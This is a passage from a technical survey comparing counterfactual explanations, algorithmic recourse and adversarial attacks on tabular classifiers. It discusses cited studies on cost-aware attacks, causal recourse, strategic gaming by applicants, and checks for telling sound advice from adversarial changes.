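Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, doubt that attacks on tables need to be imperceptible. They ask whether changing a payment from $200 to $201 is perceptible, and why it would matter if a change to $2,000 also gets past the detector. They replace distance with the attacker's cost, for instance in dollars, and define two kinds of attacker:

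- The first attacks if the cost stays within a fixed budget.
- The second attacks if the gain minus the cost, called the utility, reaches a chosen minimum.

Their search changes one feature at a time and gives priority to changes that move the model's score most for their cost. They tested it on data about Twitter bots, card payments and home loans. Nearly every attack on one fraud-detection neural network succeeded, with an average profit of $125. For home loans, the average utility was between $400,000 and $600,000.

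Kireev and colleagues state that they don't require the true class to stay the same. They consider an attack a real threat whenever the attacker reaches the goal with a feasible change within budget. Leaving out that requirement matters for home loans, though not for bots or stolen cards. An applicant who qualifies by truthfully improving her finances gains the loan at some cost to herself, just as a liar does, and the utility formula doesn't include repayment. The $400,000 is therefore what a successful applicant stands to gain, and the bank may lose nothing.

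For comparison, Kireev and colleagues also trained models that ignore every feature the attacker can change, so no attack of the assumed kind can succeed against them. For Twitter bots, accuracy fell only from 77.5% to 77.3%. For home loans, where applicants could change 28 of the 33 features, it fell from 68.0% to 55.6%, not far above the 50.1% for guessing. Most of the original loan model's advantage over guessing therefore came from features that applicants can change. A bank that used the protected model would prevent applicants from gaining approval by lying about those 28 features, but it could not offer recourse based on them.

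### Attacks that obey the rules

A later line of work builds the table's rules into the search. CAPGD, an attack that Simonetto and colleagues published in 2024, extends projected gradient descent. As Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) describe it in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, it maximises:

loss(x', original label) − sum of penalties for broken rules

For the rule about total debt, the penalty could be the difference between the total and the sum of its parts. After each step, CAPGD also repairs the row to satisfy the rules. The combined attack CAA runs CAPGD first, then runs a slower evolutionary search on the rows where CAPGD fails. Simonetto and colleagues used CAA in TabularBench, a 2024 benchmark that discards changed rows if they break the rules. They found that all the deep-learning models they tested were vulnerable.

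TabularBench didn't include tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL. Their developers train these networks in advance, largely on artificial tables. A bank using one supplies labelled examples, called the context, and a new row, and the network predicts the row's label without further training.

Djilani and colleagues attacked two of these models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, on three TabularBench datasets. One was LCLD, a table of credit applications with 28 features and nine rules. Under attack, TabPFNv2 still gave the original label for 8.5% of the rows tested and TabICL for 10.2%. The most robust conventional model, STG, did so for 52.6%.

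Good results on noisy data have not been a reliable sign of resistance to attacks. A model can cope with disturbances to its data on average and still change its prediction for most rows when an attack tailors the change to each one. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) reports that TabPFN stayed accurate on artificial tables with irrelevant columns and mislabelled examples. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN's average score on 49 datasets fell from 0.854 to 0.756 under the worst of eight manipulations, but it still beat the tree ensemble XGBoost under all eight.

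Djilani and colleagues scored the changed rows against their original labels, so the 8.5% doesn't show that TabPFNv2 was wrong about the other 91.5%. The rules ensure that a changed row is consistent, but a consistent change, such as paying off a credit card, may also change the correct label. It is unclear how closely the attacks on LCLD resemble recourse. The paper describes an attacker who wants a positive decision, such as approval, but measures accuracy on rows whose true label is already positive. If "positive" means approval in both places, the attacks turned approvals into rejections, which is the opposite of what a rejected applicant wants.

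The same doubt applies to defences. Djilani and colleagues raised a foundation model's accuracy under attack on LCLD from 9.9% to 41.2% by replacing some of its context with attacked rows. STG reached 81.5% with adversarial training. If the attacked rows keep their old labels, such a defence protects the bank against false statements, but the model may also reject people who really made the same changes.

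### Attacks that resemble real data

He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, avoid explicit rules. Like the recourse method C-CHVAE, they search among an autoencoder's latent codes, so every changed row has valid categories. An attack counts as imperceptible if the new code isn't an outlier among the codes of the training data. The results for a standard neural network were:

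| Dataset | PGD: success | PGD: outliers | Autoencoder attack: success | Autoencoder attack: outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 95.8% | 78.2% | 51.0% | 16.5% |
| Phishing websites | 96.8% | 100% | 98.0% | 17.8% |
| German Credit | 89.5% | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Electricity prices | 62.6% | 0% | 80.2% | 3.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 85.4% | 0.5% | 90.8% | 5.5% |
| Forest cover | 95.0% | 100% | 88.7% | 36.1% |

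The new attack produced far fewer outliers on four of the tables. It failed on German Credit because 1,000 rows were too few to train the autoencoder, which reproduced only 74% of the categories correctly. However, the outlier rates may all be too low, because the paper's formula compares a distance with a cut-off meant for the squared distance. With 16 latent dimensions, the cut-off is 26.3 when it should be 5.1. If the code follows the formula, it missed many outliers, though the ranking of the attacks could still be right.

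When an attack makes realistic changes to a row, the row's original label may no longer be correct. He and colleagues train the autoencoder to separate the classes as well as to reproduce rows, so a large enough change to a row's code may produce a genuine member of another class. The clearest case is the handwritten digits, which the table stores as pen coordinates. If a realistic change to a 3 leads the model to classify it as a 9, the change may have produced a legible 9, as in Freiesleben's thought experiment about the perfect classifier. Plotting the coordinates would show whether it had, but He and colleagues count every such case as a successful attack.

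*TabAttackBench* (2025) also rates attacks by how often they succeed and how closely the changed rows resemble the originals. DeepFool did well on both, while attacks that limit only the largest single change altered the rows noticeably. Neither rating depends on the changed row's true label, so the attack with the best score could also provide good recourse.

### Comparing attacks with random noise

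A large change may flip a prediction whatever its direction. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* by comparing a simplified version of CAPGD with random noise. They attacked TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost on two tables of network traffic, using only rows that the model had classified correctly. Both the attack and the noise could move each standardised feature by at most ε.

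On one table, with ε = 0.5, the attack flipped 64.7% of XGBoost's predictions and noise flipped 26.1%. On the other table, the attack flipped more of TabICL's predictions than noise did, by 35.1 percentage points at ε = 0.05 but only 0.6 points at ε = 0.5. At the larger limit, TabICL was so sensitive that the direction of the change hardly mattered, which the attack's success rate alone would not have shown.

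The comparison with random noise isn't quite equal, because this kind of attack tends to push features to the limit, while a random value between −ε and ε has an average size of ε/2. Part of the attack's lead may therefore come from making larger changes. Scaling the noise to the same length as each attack's change would separate the effect of size from the effect of direction.

Nassiri and colleagues let the attack change every feature without enforcing any rules, and they caution that the resulting rows may not correspond to traffic that anyone could send. A row that matches no possible traffic has no true label, so the model cannot misclassify it. If a row does match possible traffic, someone would still have to check that the traffic is as harmful as before.

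## Causal studies: what happens when people act on the advice

An applicant can follow a bank's advice, change something in her life, and still be as likely to default as before. The same is true of an applicant who lies on a form, the case security researchers usually consider. To predict how a real change will affect an applicant's risk of default, researchers need a causal model, which describes how changing one variable affects the others.

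### A cause and a symptom

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, describe a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors with Covid. The model's inputs are whether a visitor is vaccinated and whether she has symptoms. The simulated visitors follow three rules:

- Half of them are vaccinated.
- Of the vaccinated, 91% are free of Covid, compared with 9% of the unvaccinated.
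- Of those free of Covid, 95% have no symptoms, compared with 5% of the infected.

In a structural causal model, an equation computes each variable from its direct causes and a noise term for unobserved influences. An action replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value, and the variables that depend on that variable change too. For example, getting vaccinated affects both infection and symptoms, while suppressing the symptoms doesn't affect infection or vaccination.

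A logistic regression trained on these visitors starts at −4.3, then adds 3.7 for vaccination and 5.1 for having no symptoms. The hospital lets in anyone with a positive score, which means everyone without symptoms, and this rule is correct for 95% of visitors. An unvaccinated visitor with symptoms scores −4.3, so the hospital turns her away. If she hid her symptoms with cough drops, her score would rise to 0.8 and the hospital would let her in, even though she would almost certainly have Covid.

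### Gaming and improvement

The field of strategic classification studies how people change their features to get a better decision, and how to design models that account for this. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) uses causal models to distinguish improvement, which causes a better outcome, from gaming, which changes the prediction but not the outcome. Getting vaccinated is improvement, and taking the cough drops is gaming.

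Earlier work often allowed for only gaming or only real effort. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) contrasts a 2016 framework by Hardt and colleagues, in which changing a feature never affects the outcome, with a 2020 framework by Kleinberg and Raghavan, in which people can only make real efforts. A loan table probably contains some features that affect the outcome and some that don't.

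One defence against gaming is to change the model. If the hospital ignored symptoms and admitted only vaccinated people, taking cough drops would not help anyone get admitted, but the model's accuracy would fall from 95% to 91%. König and colleagues prefer to keep symptoms in the model, because they are informative, and change the advice.

### Three kinds of recourse

They compare three methods, each of which looks for the cheapest option that meets a condition:

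- Counterfactual explanation: a new row x' for which f(x') = accept.
- Causal recourse: an action a for which P(the model accepts after a) is at least a chosen target.
- Improvement-focused causal recourse (ICR): an action a for which P(the outcome is good after a) is at least a chosen target.

Causal recourse takes the side effects of an action into account. In the table, a vaccinated visitor with symptoms still has a score of −0.6, so changing only the vaccination column doesn't flip the prediction. But vaccination would also relieve the symptoms of the visitor in the example, and the hospital would then admit her. Causal recourse would therefore recommend vaccination if it had the lower cost. Since vaccination has a cost of 0.5 and cough drops have a cost of 0.1, both counterfactual explanations and causal recourse recommend the cough drops.

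ICR rules them out because they leave her with a 0.5% chance of being free of Covid. Its estimate for vaccination depends on how much the hospital knows. If the hospital has only data on past visitors and the causal graph, which shows what influences what, ICR estimates an average for similar people, which is 91%. With the full equations, ICR can also use her symptoms to infer her unobserved circumstances, and the estimate rises to 99.5%.

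### From a better outcome to acceptance

ICR doesn't require the model to accept the person after the change. König and colleagues argue that this requirement would be redundant if the model accepted everyone who improved, and would otherwise rule out useful advice because of the model's shortcomings. They also object to promising acceptance for changes that don't improve the outcome, since the institution would then have to misclassify people.

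Applicants still need to know their chances of acceptance, and ICR can guarantee a minimum. Let γ be the probability of a good outcome after the action, t the model's threshold and η the probability of acceptance. Suppose the model's average score after the action equals γ. Accepted people score at most 1 and rejected people at most t, so γ can't exceed η + (1 − η)·t. Rearranging gives:

η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

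With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90% of people who follow the advice will be accepted. For the hospital's group estimate of 0.91, the guaranteed acceptance rate is at least 82%, and the actual rate is 87%.

For group estimates, the average score equals γ if the model predicts as well as its features allow, no unobserved variable influences several of the others, and the changed rows resemble rows in the training data. For individual estimates, the institution needs a second predictor that also uses the person's old row and the action she took.

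König and colleagues tested the methods on four simulated datasets, with 200 people in each of ten runs. The table gives the results for individual estimates and a target of 95%:

| Simulated data | Good outcome: counterfactual | Good outcome: causal recourse | Good outcome: ICR | Cost: causal recourse | Cost: ICR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, all causes | 41% | 49% | 95% | 2.44 | 4.08 |
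| Three features, one an effect | 17% | 23% | 96% | 2.18 | 3.32 |
| Programming skill | 0% | 0% | 98% | 0.11 | 11.23 |
| Covid screening | 0% | 0% | 95% | 0.54 | 1.97 |

The original model accepted at least 98% of the counterfactuals on every dataset, so nearly all of them would count as successes if judged by validity alone. On the programming data, the counterfactuals and causal recourse recommended only changes to applicants' GitHub profiles, such as adding commits (saved changes to code), while ICR recommended a degree or work experience. ICR's recommendations cost about a hundred times as much as causal recourse's on this dataset, but König and colleagues set the costs themselves, at 5 per unit of experience or education and 0.0001 per commit.

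Even when every feature was a cause, the first two methods produced a good outcome less than half the time. They stop once the model's score passes 0.5, where a good outcome is about as likely as a bad one.

Models refitted on the same data accepted 60% to 76% of the counterfactuals on three datasets. On the Covid data, they accepted all of the counterfactuals but only 95% of the ICR recommendations. König and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they describe counterfactuals and causal recourse as unlikely to survive a refit. The results also show that agreement between models was no sign that the advice improved anyone's outcome.

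ICR also became less reliable with less causal knowledge. When only the causal graph was known, 73% of people had a good outcome on the Covid data, against a target of 85%. The group average includes people the model had already accepted, and rejected people tend to do worse than that average.

### When the model learns from people who followed the advice

If the hospital retrains its model on equal numbers of visitors from before and after they acted on the advice, the new model relies less on symptoms and rejects everyone who is unvaccinated. Only about 13% of the people who took cough drops happened to be vaccinated, so the hospital turns the other 87% away again.

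König, Fokkema and colleagues analyse this problem in their 2025 paper on performative validity. Recourse is performatively valid if an optimal model refitted to new data still accepts everyone whom the original model accepted after they acted on advice. This must be true whatever share of the new data comes from people who followed advice. They prove that recourse is performatively valid if, once someone's new features are known, also knowing that she acted on advice doesn't help to predict her outcome. Cough drops don't meet this condition, because a visitor who used them to hide her symptoms is much more likely to be infected than one who never had symptoms.

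If no unobserved variable influences several of the others, recourse can fail in only two ways. One is that people change an effect of the outcome. Suppose a psychiatric ward uses a patient's average score and a short test of that day's mood to decide whether the patient may go out for the day. Higher scores are better. In the paper's equations, a patient with an average of −1 and a test score of 1 has a 50% chance of being safe to go out, but only a 16% chance if the patient got the 1 by learning which answers to give. Once the data include such patients, the estimate for those two scores falls below 50%, and the refitted model rejects everyone who has them.

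The other is that effects influence who receives advice, even if the advice concerns only causes. In another example, a company hires programmers, whose qualification depends on whether they have a degree and how independently they work. The company can't observe independence, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Applicants need more than 0.55 to be qualified without a degree, or more than 0.45 with one. All graduates are active on GitHub, but among people without a degree, only the qualified are. The company accepts graduates, 55% of whom are qualified, and rejects people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity.

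All these rejected people have an independence of 0.55 or less. A degree would qualify only those above 0.45, or 18% of the group. If the whole group gets degrees and makes up a fifth of graduates, the share of graduates who are qualified falls to 47.6%. The refitted model then rejects every graduate, including those who never received advice. Individual ICR with a target above 18% would not have recommended the degree, but ICR based on group averages would have recommended it at any target up to 55%.

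König, Fokkema and colleagues prove that advice about causes stays valid under either of two further assumptions:

- The unobserved influences change at random between applications, as the weather might for the patient's mood.
- These influences stay the same, and the old and new features reveal the same information about them. This holds for linear equations in which the noise is added or multiplied.

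Neither assumption covers the more realistic case that Plečko and colleagues model, where some circumstances carry over and others change.

The paper's experiments used five artificial settings and one with a causal model fitted to real data on first-year college grades. Each had one cause and one effect, and a third of the data for refitting came from people who had acted on advice. The table shows the change in their acceptance rate after the refit, in percentage points, using the individual versions of causal recourse and ICR:

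| Setting | Counterfactual | Causal recourse | ICR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, added noise | −94 | −93 | 0 |
| Linear, multiplied noise | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, added noise | −88 | −87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, multiplied noise | −1 | −16 | 0 |
| Cubic | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| College grades | −81 | −81 | 0 |

The near-total failures depend on the design, because König, Fokkema and colleagues made changing the effect always take less effort than changing a cause. The experiments show how badly gaming can backfire, but not how often a real search would lead to it. In the fourth setting, following counterfactuals made a good outcome 16 percentage points less likely on average. Refitting the model hardly changed these people's acceptance rate, so a refit doesn't always expose unsound advice.

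*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) treats advice and retraining as a repeated process in which people's responses to one model change the data for the next. It presents algorithms with convergence guarantees for this setting.

### More errors across the population

Recourse can lead to more errors even when the model is the best possible and people really improve. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) considers what happens when recourse moves people to the decision boundary. Suppose a bank rejects people with a 10% chance of repaying, which is the right decision for 90% of them. At the boundary of an optimal model, the chance of repaying is 50%. If these people really improve that much, the bank accepts them all and is wrong about half. Freiesleben's perfect classifier would avoid this problem, but no model can be perfect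 when people with the same features have different outcomes.

Fokkema and colleagues prove that the error rate rises in both cases they study. In the compliant case, people's chance of a good outcome changes to match their new features, while in the defiant case it stays the same. Fokkema and colleagues avoid the word "gaming" because people may follow useless advice in good faith.

In one example with two equally common classes, the error rate starts at about 12% (rounded to 0.1 in the paper). If everyone the model rejects follows recourse, the error rate rises to 31% in the compliant case and 50% in the defiant case.

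People can be better off even when the error rate rises. In the compliant case of this example, the bank makes more mistakes, but the group becomes more creditworthy overall, as the share of people with a good outcome rises from 50% to 69%. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how much harm a default does compared with a wrongly refused loan, but the proof counts each as one error. Fokkema and colleagues suggest studying cases where users and institutions value the results differently.

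The increase in the error rate also depends on people stopping at the decision boundary. If everyone the model rejected continued past it until they had a 95% chance of a good outcome, as ICR might require, and the model accepted them all, the error rate would fall to about 9%. Fokkema and colleagues note that many methods that go past the boundary account for how realistic the result is but not for the probability of a good outcome, so they would avoid the increase only by luck.

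A bank that expects people to make changes of up to a certain size could instead move its decision boundary by the same amount, making approval harder. The same people would then get loans as without recourse, but some would have to make a change first. In the defiant case this change is pointless, while in the compliant case it reduces their risk of default, so the bank makes fewer errors.

Experiments on real tabular data mostly agreed with the proof. On census data, the method of Wachter and colleagues raised the error rate of a logistic regression from 21% to 30% and that of one neural network from 16% to 38%, but the error rate of an ensemble of decision trees fell from 15% to 5%. Fokkema and colleagues suggest that such exceptions may occur when a model is little better than guessing about the people it rejects. As in the study by Leemann and colleagues, the true labels came from another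 classifier. The experiments also assumed the compliant case, so they leave out any additional errors from gaming.

### How much causal knowledge is enough

Banks rarely have a causal graph, let alone the equations. König and colleagues acknowledge this and add that it is hard to test whether unobserved variables influence several others. They gave ICR the correct causal model in all their simulations, so the results don't show how much worse it would perform if the graph contained a mistake.

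They reply that nobody can guide action without causal knowledge. Strategic classification has the same difficulty. In *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), Horowitz and Rosenfeld describe an earlier result that learning to encourage improvement always involves a non-trivial problem of causal inference. A bank that gives ordinary counterfactuals as advice doesn't avoid this problem, because it assumes that people who change their features will repay as often as people who already had the new values.

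Some advice can be ruled out without a full model. If the hospital knows that symptoms don't cause infection, it can reject cough drops as a recommendation without estimating any probabilities. The order of events can also be enough. For example, passing the bar exam after law school can't improve a student's first-year grades.

A bank can know which changes to exclude and still misjudge how much the remaining ones would help. Suppose a stable home makes people more likely to own pets, earn more and repay. A bank that knows pets don't cause repayment can stop recommending them. But if its table has no column for housing, it may still overestimate the benefit of a higher income, because some of the apparent benefit comes from the stable home. The acceptance guarantee for group estimates doesn't apply in this case.

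Other features are hard to classify as causes or symptoms. A high number of recent credit inquiries may be a symptom of money trouble, but the new loans that follow can also cause a default. A bank that excluded every doubtful feature would give safer advice, but might have none for some applicants. Partial causal knowledge therefore gives a bank good reason to withhold some recommendations, but little basis for promising that the others will work.

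### Evidence from people

The evidence that ICR improves outcomes, and that other recourse can backfire after a refit, comes from proofs and simulations. No published field study appears to have given rejected applicants recourse and then recorded whether they followed it, got the loan and repaid.

The closest experiments on recourse itself, reported by Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (2025), used an invented task in which participants acted as career counsellors and chose courses for students whom a model had rejected for an internship. Some participants saw a counterfactual, while others saw reason codes, a list of the features that mattered most. Both groups' plans led to acceptance about equally often. When the timetable made the recommended courses slow to complete, participants who saw a counterfactual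 chose plans that took longer than those of participants who saw reason codes. Showing two counterfactuals led to acceptance more often than showing reason codes, but the plans were still slower. The experiments did not test whether the courses would have made the students better interns.

Field experiments on credit show that information can change how people handle their debts. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman studied more than 400,000 people with student loans and found that messages telling them they could view their credit score reduced late payments and raised their scores. Liao, Martin, Wang and colleagues, in *What If Borrowers Were Informed about Credit Reporting?*, found that credit warnings reduced default rates by 3.7 to 7 percentage points. Default is the outcome a lender wants to predict, so the drop is evidence of improvement.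 But neither intervention told borrowers which features to change to get a model's approval, so the results can't show whether people would game a model if a counterfactual showed them how.

A lender could test what happens when people act on the advice by randomly giving rejected applicants only the reasons for the rejection, an ordinary counterfactual, or advice limited to likely causes of repayment. It would have to lend to some people who reapplied and still fell short of the model's threshold, because otherwise it couldn't learn whether they would have repaid.

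## Checks that separate the two kinds of output

A bank has to decide whether to send advice years before it can find out whether the people who followed it repay, so for now it can only examine the changed application. Only the person or process that sets the true label can show directly whether the model is right about that application. All other checks measure something that often accompanies a correct prediction, such as similarity to past customers, so each will sometimes pass bad advice and reject good advice.

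### Asking whoever sets the label

Leemann and colleagues note that a bank can ask its experts to decide on a limited number of applications. Suppose the experts see a random sample of 100 changed applications that the model accepts, and approve 70. If the experts are always right, about 30% of the bank's recommendations are adversarial, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 40%. Even if they approved all 100, an adversarial share of up to 3% would be plausible.

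Reviewers make mistakes too, and the bank can estimate how many by giving them past applications with known outcomes. Suppose they approve 90% of good risks and 20% of bad risks. If a share s of the changed applications describes good risks, the expected approval rate is:

0.9 · s + 0.2 · (1 − s)

This equals 0.70 when s is 0.71. If the reviewers approved 40% of bad risks, the same 70 approvals would mean s is only 0.60. The correction is rough, because outcomes are known only for people who got loans, and reviewers may be less accurate on the unusual combinations that a search produces.

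Reviewing a sample shows how often the advice is bad but not which of the unreviewed recommendations are bad. To protect a particular applicant, someone has to review the recommendation she received. Reviewers also judge the row as if it described an existing customer, so their approval doesn't show that making the change would cause her to repay.

### A second model

An easier substitute is to classify the changed application with a second model, trained on separate customers. In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) use the term "oracle score" for the share of cases on which the two models agree. They proposed it because tiny changes that looked like attacks scored well on the usual measures. The check relies on such changes being specific to one model, and they acknowledge that an attack may fool both.

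Their own tests on images show how often that might happen. On photographs of faces, the method of Wachter and colleagues made small changes that Hvilshøj and colleagues describe as adversarial-like, yet the second model agreed with 83% of them, compared with 90% for a method that made larger, more realistic changes. On handwritten digits, the second model agreed with 73% of the small changes when pixel values ran from −0.5 to 0.5, but with 48% after Hvilshøj and colleagues rescaled the same images to run from 0 to 1 and retrained the models.

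A second model is more reliable for ranking methods than for estimating how much of the advice is bad. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, six classifiers differed considerably in accuracy and in how many changed diagnoses they found, but they ranked the methods almost identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.95.

Training the second model on different customers guards against errors that arose by chance in the first sample, but not against errors from a real correlation, such as one between pets and repayment. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) instead uses as its oracle a committee of other models trained on the same images as the model under test, and calls this a cheap though imperfect proxy for human judgement.

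Splitting the data also leaves less for training each model. A bank with 1,000 past customers might have to train each model on 500, and a weaker second model will reject some sound recommendations. It can also accept bad ones. On German Credit, where models barely beat predicting that everyone is a good risk, a second model could agree with nearly every recommendation because it approves nearly everyone.

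### Justified counterfactuals

In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case and the model predicts the same class along the whole path. For example, an accepted application is unjustified if it lies in an isolated region of acceptances that contains no correctly accepted customer from the training data.

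A computer can't test every point on every path, so the procedure approximates paths with chains of nearby points. For a rejected applicant, it works as follows:

1. Find the nearest training case that the model correctly accepts. The distance to this case sets the radius of a ball around the applicant.
2. Draw many random points in the ball and keep those that the model accepts.
3. Link any two of these points that lie within a small distance ε of each other, and treat the training case as one of the points. Every point that a chain of links joins to the training case is justified.
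4. If some groups of points remain unconnected, extend the search to the next nearest correctly accepted case, draw points in the added layer and link again. Stop when every group has either joined a training case or stopped growing. Groups that never join one are unjustified.

To check one particular counterfactual, the procedure starts from that point instead of from the applicant. Laugel and colleagues ran both versions, mostly on random forests with 200 trees. They applied the second version only to people at high risk, for whom more than a quarter of the nearby points with the new prediction were unjustified. The last two columns give the results for two search methods, Growing Spheres and LORE:

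| Data and model | People with any unjustified points nearby | Average share of nearby points that are unjustified | Unjustified results, Growing Spheres | Unjustified results, LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons (artificial), random forest | 37% | 7.0% | 33% | 17% |
| Boston Housing, random forest | 63% | 16.0% | 16% | 0% |
| Boston Housing, support vector classifier | 29% | 6.1% | 7% | 0% |
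| COMPAS, random forest | 81% | 26.6% | 6% | 2% |

The 81% for COMPAS counts everyone with at least one unjustified point among all those drawn, so it makes the problem look worse than it is. When Growing Spheres searched for counterfactuals for the people at highest risk, only 6% of its results were unjustified. *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanation* (2019), a follow-up by Laugel and colleagues, reports that the learning algorithm heavily affects how vulnerable a model is, and that searches can reduce the risk by going farther from the original input.

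The check has a serious gap as a way to tell recourse from adversarial examples. Laugel and colleagues note that logistic regression never has unjustified counterfactuals. Its decision boundary is flat, so a straight line between any two accepted inputs stays on the accepted side. In the two-rule loan example, the applicant who gets three pets has an income of −1 and a score of 0.2. A customer with an income of 1, no pets and a good repayment record has a score of 1. The score rises steadily from 0.2 to 1 on the line between them, so the advice to get three pets counts as justified, as does every other adversarial recommendation this model can produce. Laugel and colleagues remark at the end of their paper that adversarial examples seemed to meet the definition too in ongoing experiments.

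The procedure can also raise false alarms. If only a narrow corridor connects a counterfactual to past cases, the random points may miss it. A larger ε makes this less likely but can let a chain jump across a strip of rejected inputs. The problem grows with the number of columns. In a 20-dimensional ball, half the volume lies in the outermost 3.4% of the radius, so few random points fall near the applicant. Laugel and colleagues designed the procedure for tables with few columns and left wider tables to future work.

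### Closeness to real cases

A counterfactual can connect to a past customer and still be far from all of them. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, therefore measure distance separately:

(distance from the counterfactual to the nearest correctly classified case of its new class) / (distance from that case to its own nearest neighbour in the same group)

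A value around 1 means that the counterfactual is about as close to real cases as those cases are to each other. On a two-feature version of the iris dataset, one counterfactual from Growing Spheres scored 0.82 and one from another method, HCLS, scored 12.98. But 86.7% of HCLS's results scored below 3.

The nine past customers from the earlier example show how this can go wrong, if none of them has pets. DeepFool's recommendation moves the applicant to an income of −0.138 with 0.345 pets. The nearest customer who repaid has an income of 0.1 and is 0.42 away. The next one has an income of 0.3, which is 0.2 from the first, so the ratio is 0.42/0.2 = 2.1. If the applicant instead raised her income to 2.0 and got no pets, the nearest customer would have an income of 1.0 and be 1.0 away. That customer's own neighbour is 0.4 away, so the ratio would be 1.0/0.4 = 2.5, making the correct row look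 less typical than the adversarial one.

Measuring density instead of distance has the same weakness. In the earlier population, where incomes follow a standard normal distribution and 5% of applicants have one pet, about 1 applicant in 260 has one pet and an income between −0.3 and −0.1. The model wrongly accepts all of them. Only about 1 applicant in 4,300 has an income above 3.5, and the model correctly accepts them. A rule that rejected any row rarer than 1 in 1,000 would keep the errors and discard the correct predictions.

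In *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026) estimate density with a classifier. They add uniformly random points to the training data and train the classifier to recognise these noise points as an extra class. Where real cases of the desired class are common, the classifier scores that class much higher than noise. In theory, the difference between the two scores equals the logarithm of the density plus a constant.

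Tan and colleagues use this estimate to steer a search away from sparse regions. With too little noise, the search took shortcuts through such regions, and they write that it then produced adversarial examples, but the measured effect was a fall in the number of other models that accepted the results. They also warn that some meaningful cases are rare and that past data may contain few people from some groups. If a bank discarded every unusual recommendation, people from those groups would be more likely to get no advice.

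### Agreement among accurate models

When several models classify real customers about equally well but disagree about a changed application, some of them must be wrong about it. Tan and colleagues tested counterfactuals from five methods on seven kinds of model, including nearest neighbours, tree ensembles and neural networks. The last column shows the average share of models that gave the desired prediction:

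| Table | Average accuracy on real cases | Votes for the desired class, lowest to highest method |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.8% | 65.9% to 90.1% |
| COMPAS | 67.5% | 38.5% to 72.9% |
| HELOC | 71.1% | 44.4% to 76.5% |
| Blood | 79.9% | 28.5% to 66.2% |

If every counterfactual really belonged to the desired class, the share of votes for that class would equal the models' accuracy on the counterfactuals. For the weakest method on Adult, that accuracy would be 66%, well below the 86% on real cases. Either some of the counterfactuals were adversarial or the models were much less accurate on them than on real people, and we can't tell which from the votes.

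A simple vote also counts a confident prediction the same as a narrow one. Tan and colleagues therefore measure disagreement from the models' probabilities, using mutual information, which is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. Disagreement between two models is greatest when one gives an applicant a 0% chance of repaying and the other gives her 100%, and it is zero when both give her 50%, even though both predictions are uncertain. On Adult, disagreement rose sharply as density fell. It generally rose on HELOC too, but with more fluctuation.

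A case deserves a closer look when models disagree about it, but their agreement is less trustworthy. If seven models were each wrong about 30% of cases and their errors were independent, all seven would be wrong in about 0.02% of cases. But models trained on the same columns and customers don't make independent errors. In the simulated Covid screening, models refitted on the same data accepted every counterfactual whose advice to infected visitors was to hide their symptoms.

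Requiring models to agree can also exclude good advice. Suppose self-employed people with irregular incomes repay reliably but make up 1% of the data. A flexible model may learn this while six simpler ones don't, and a majority vote would then reject the correct prediction.

### Which features changed

A person can check whether the changed features have anything to do with the outcome. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* uses this check to separate "true" from "false" counterfactuals. If a changed feature isn't causal, the model may have learned a shortcut. The check needs no second model, and a person can use it to reject the advice about pets immediately.

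Hvilshøj and colleagues tried an automatic version on artificial images in which a few coloured pixels in the top left corner determine the label and the handwritten digit is irrelevant. They trained one model to classify the corner and another to classify the digit, then measured how much each model's output changed from the original image to the counterfactual. The method of Wachter and colleagues altered the digits as well as the corner. The oracle score barely reflected this, since a second model still agreed with 88% of that method's valid counterfactuals.

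To tell a counterfactual explanation from an adversarial example, an inspector has to check which columns changed, how large the change is, and whether the original rejection was correct. A change to income alone can be too small to justify a different decision. If the original rejection was a mistake, the new prediction can be right even though only an irrelevant column changed.

Features that nobody can change are also easy to mistake for irrelevant ones. In *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*, Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2026) give the example of advice to lower the risk of diabetes by altering sex, age and pregnancy status, which they call impractical and irrelevant. The advice is impractical, but younger people do have a lower risk of diabetes, so a model that predicts a lower risk for a younger patient may be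 right. The counterfactual is useless as advice, but that doesn't make it adversarial.

DANCE, a method by Bobek and colleagues, searches for counterfactuals that respect dependencies between features. It can learn the rules for these dependencies from data, or experts can write them, for example that a man has no chance of being pregnant. An inspector can see and correct these rules more easily than a density estimate. Bobek and colleagues treat the rules as limits on what is plausible, not as a causal model. They call a counterfactual correct if the model predicts the desired class, so a row that follows all the rules can still be misclassified.

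### A verifier that compares two applications

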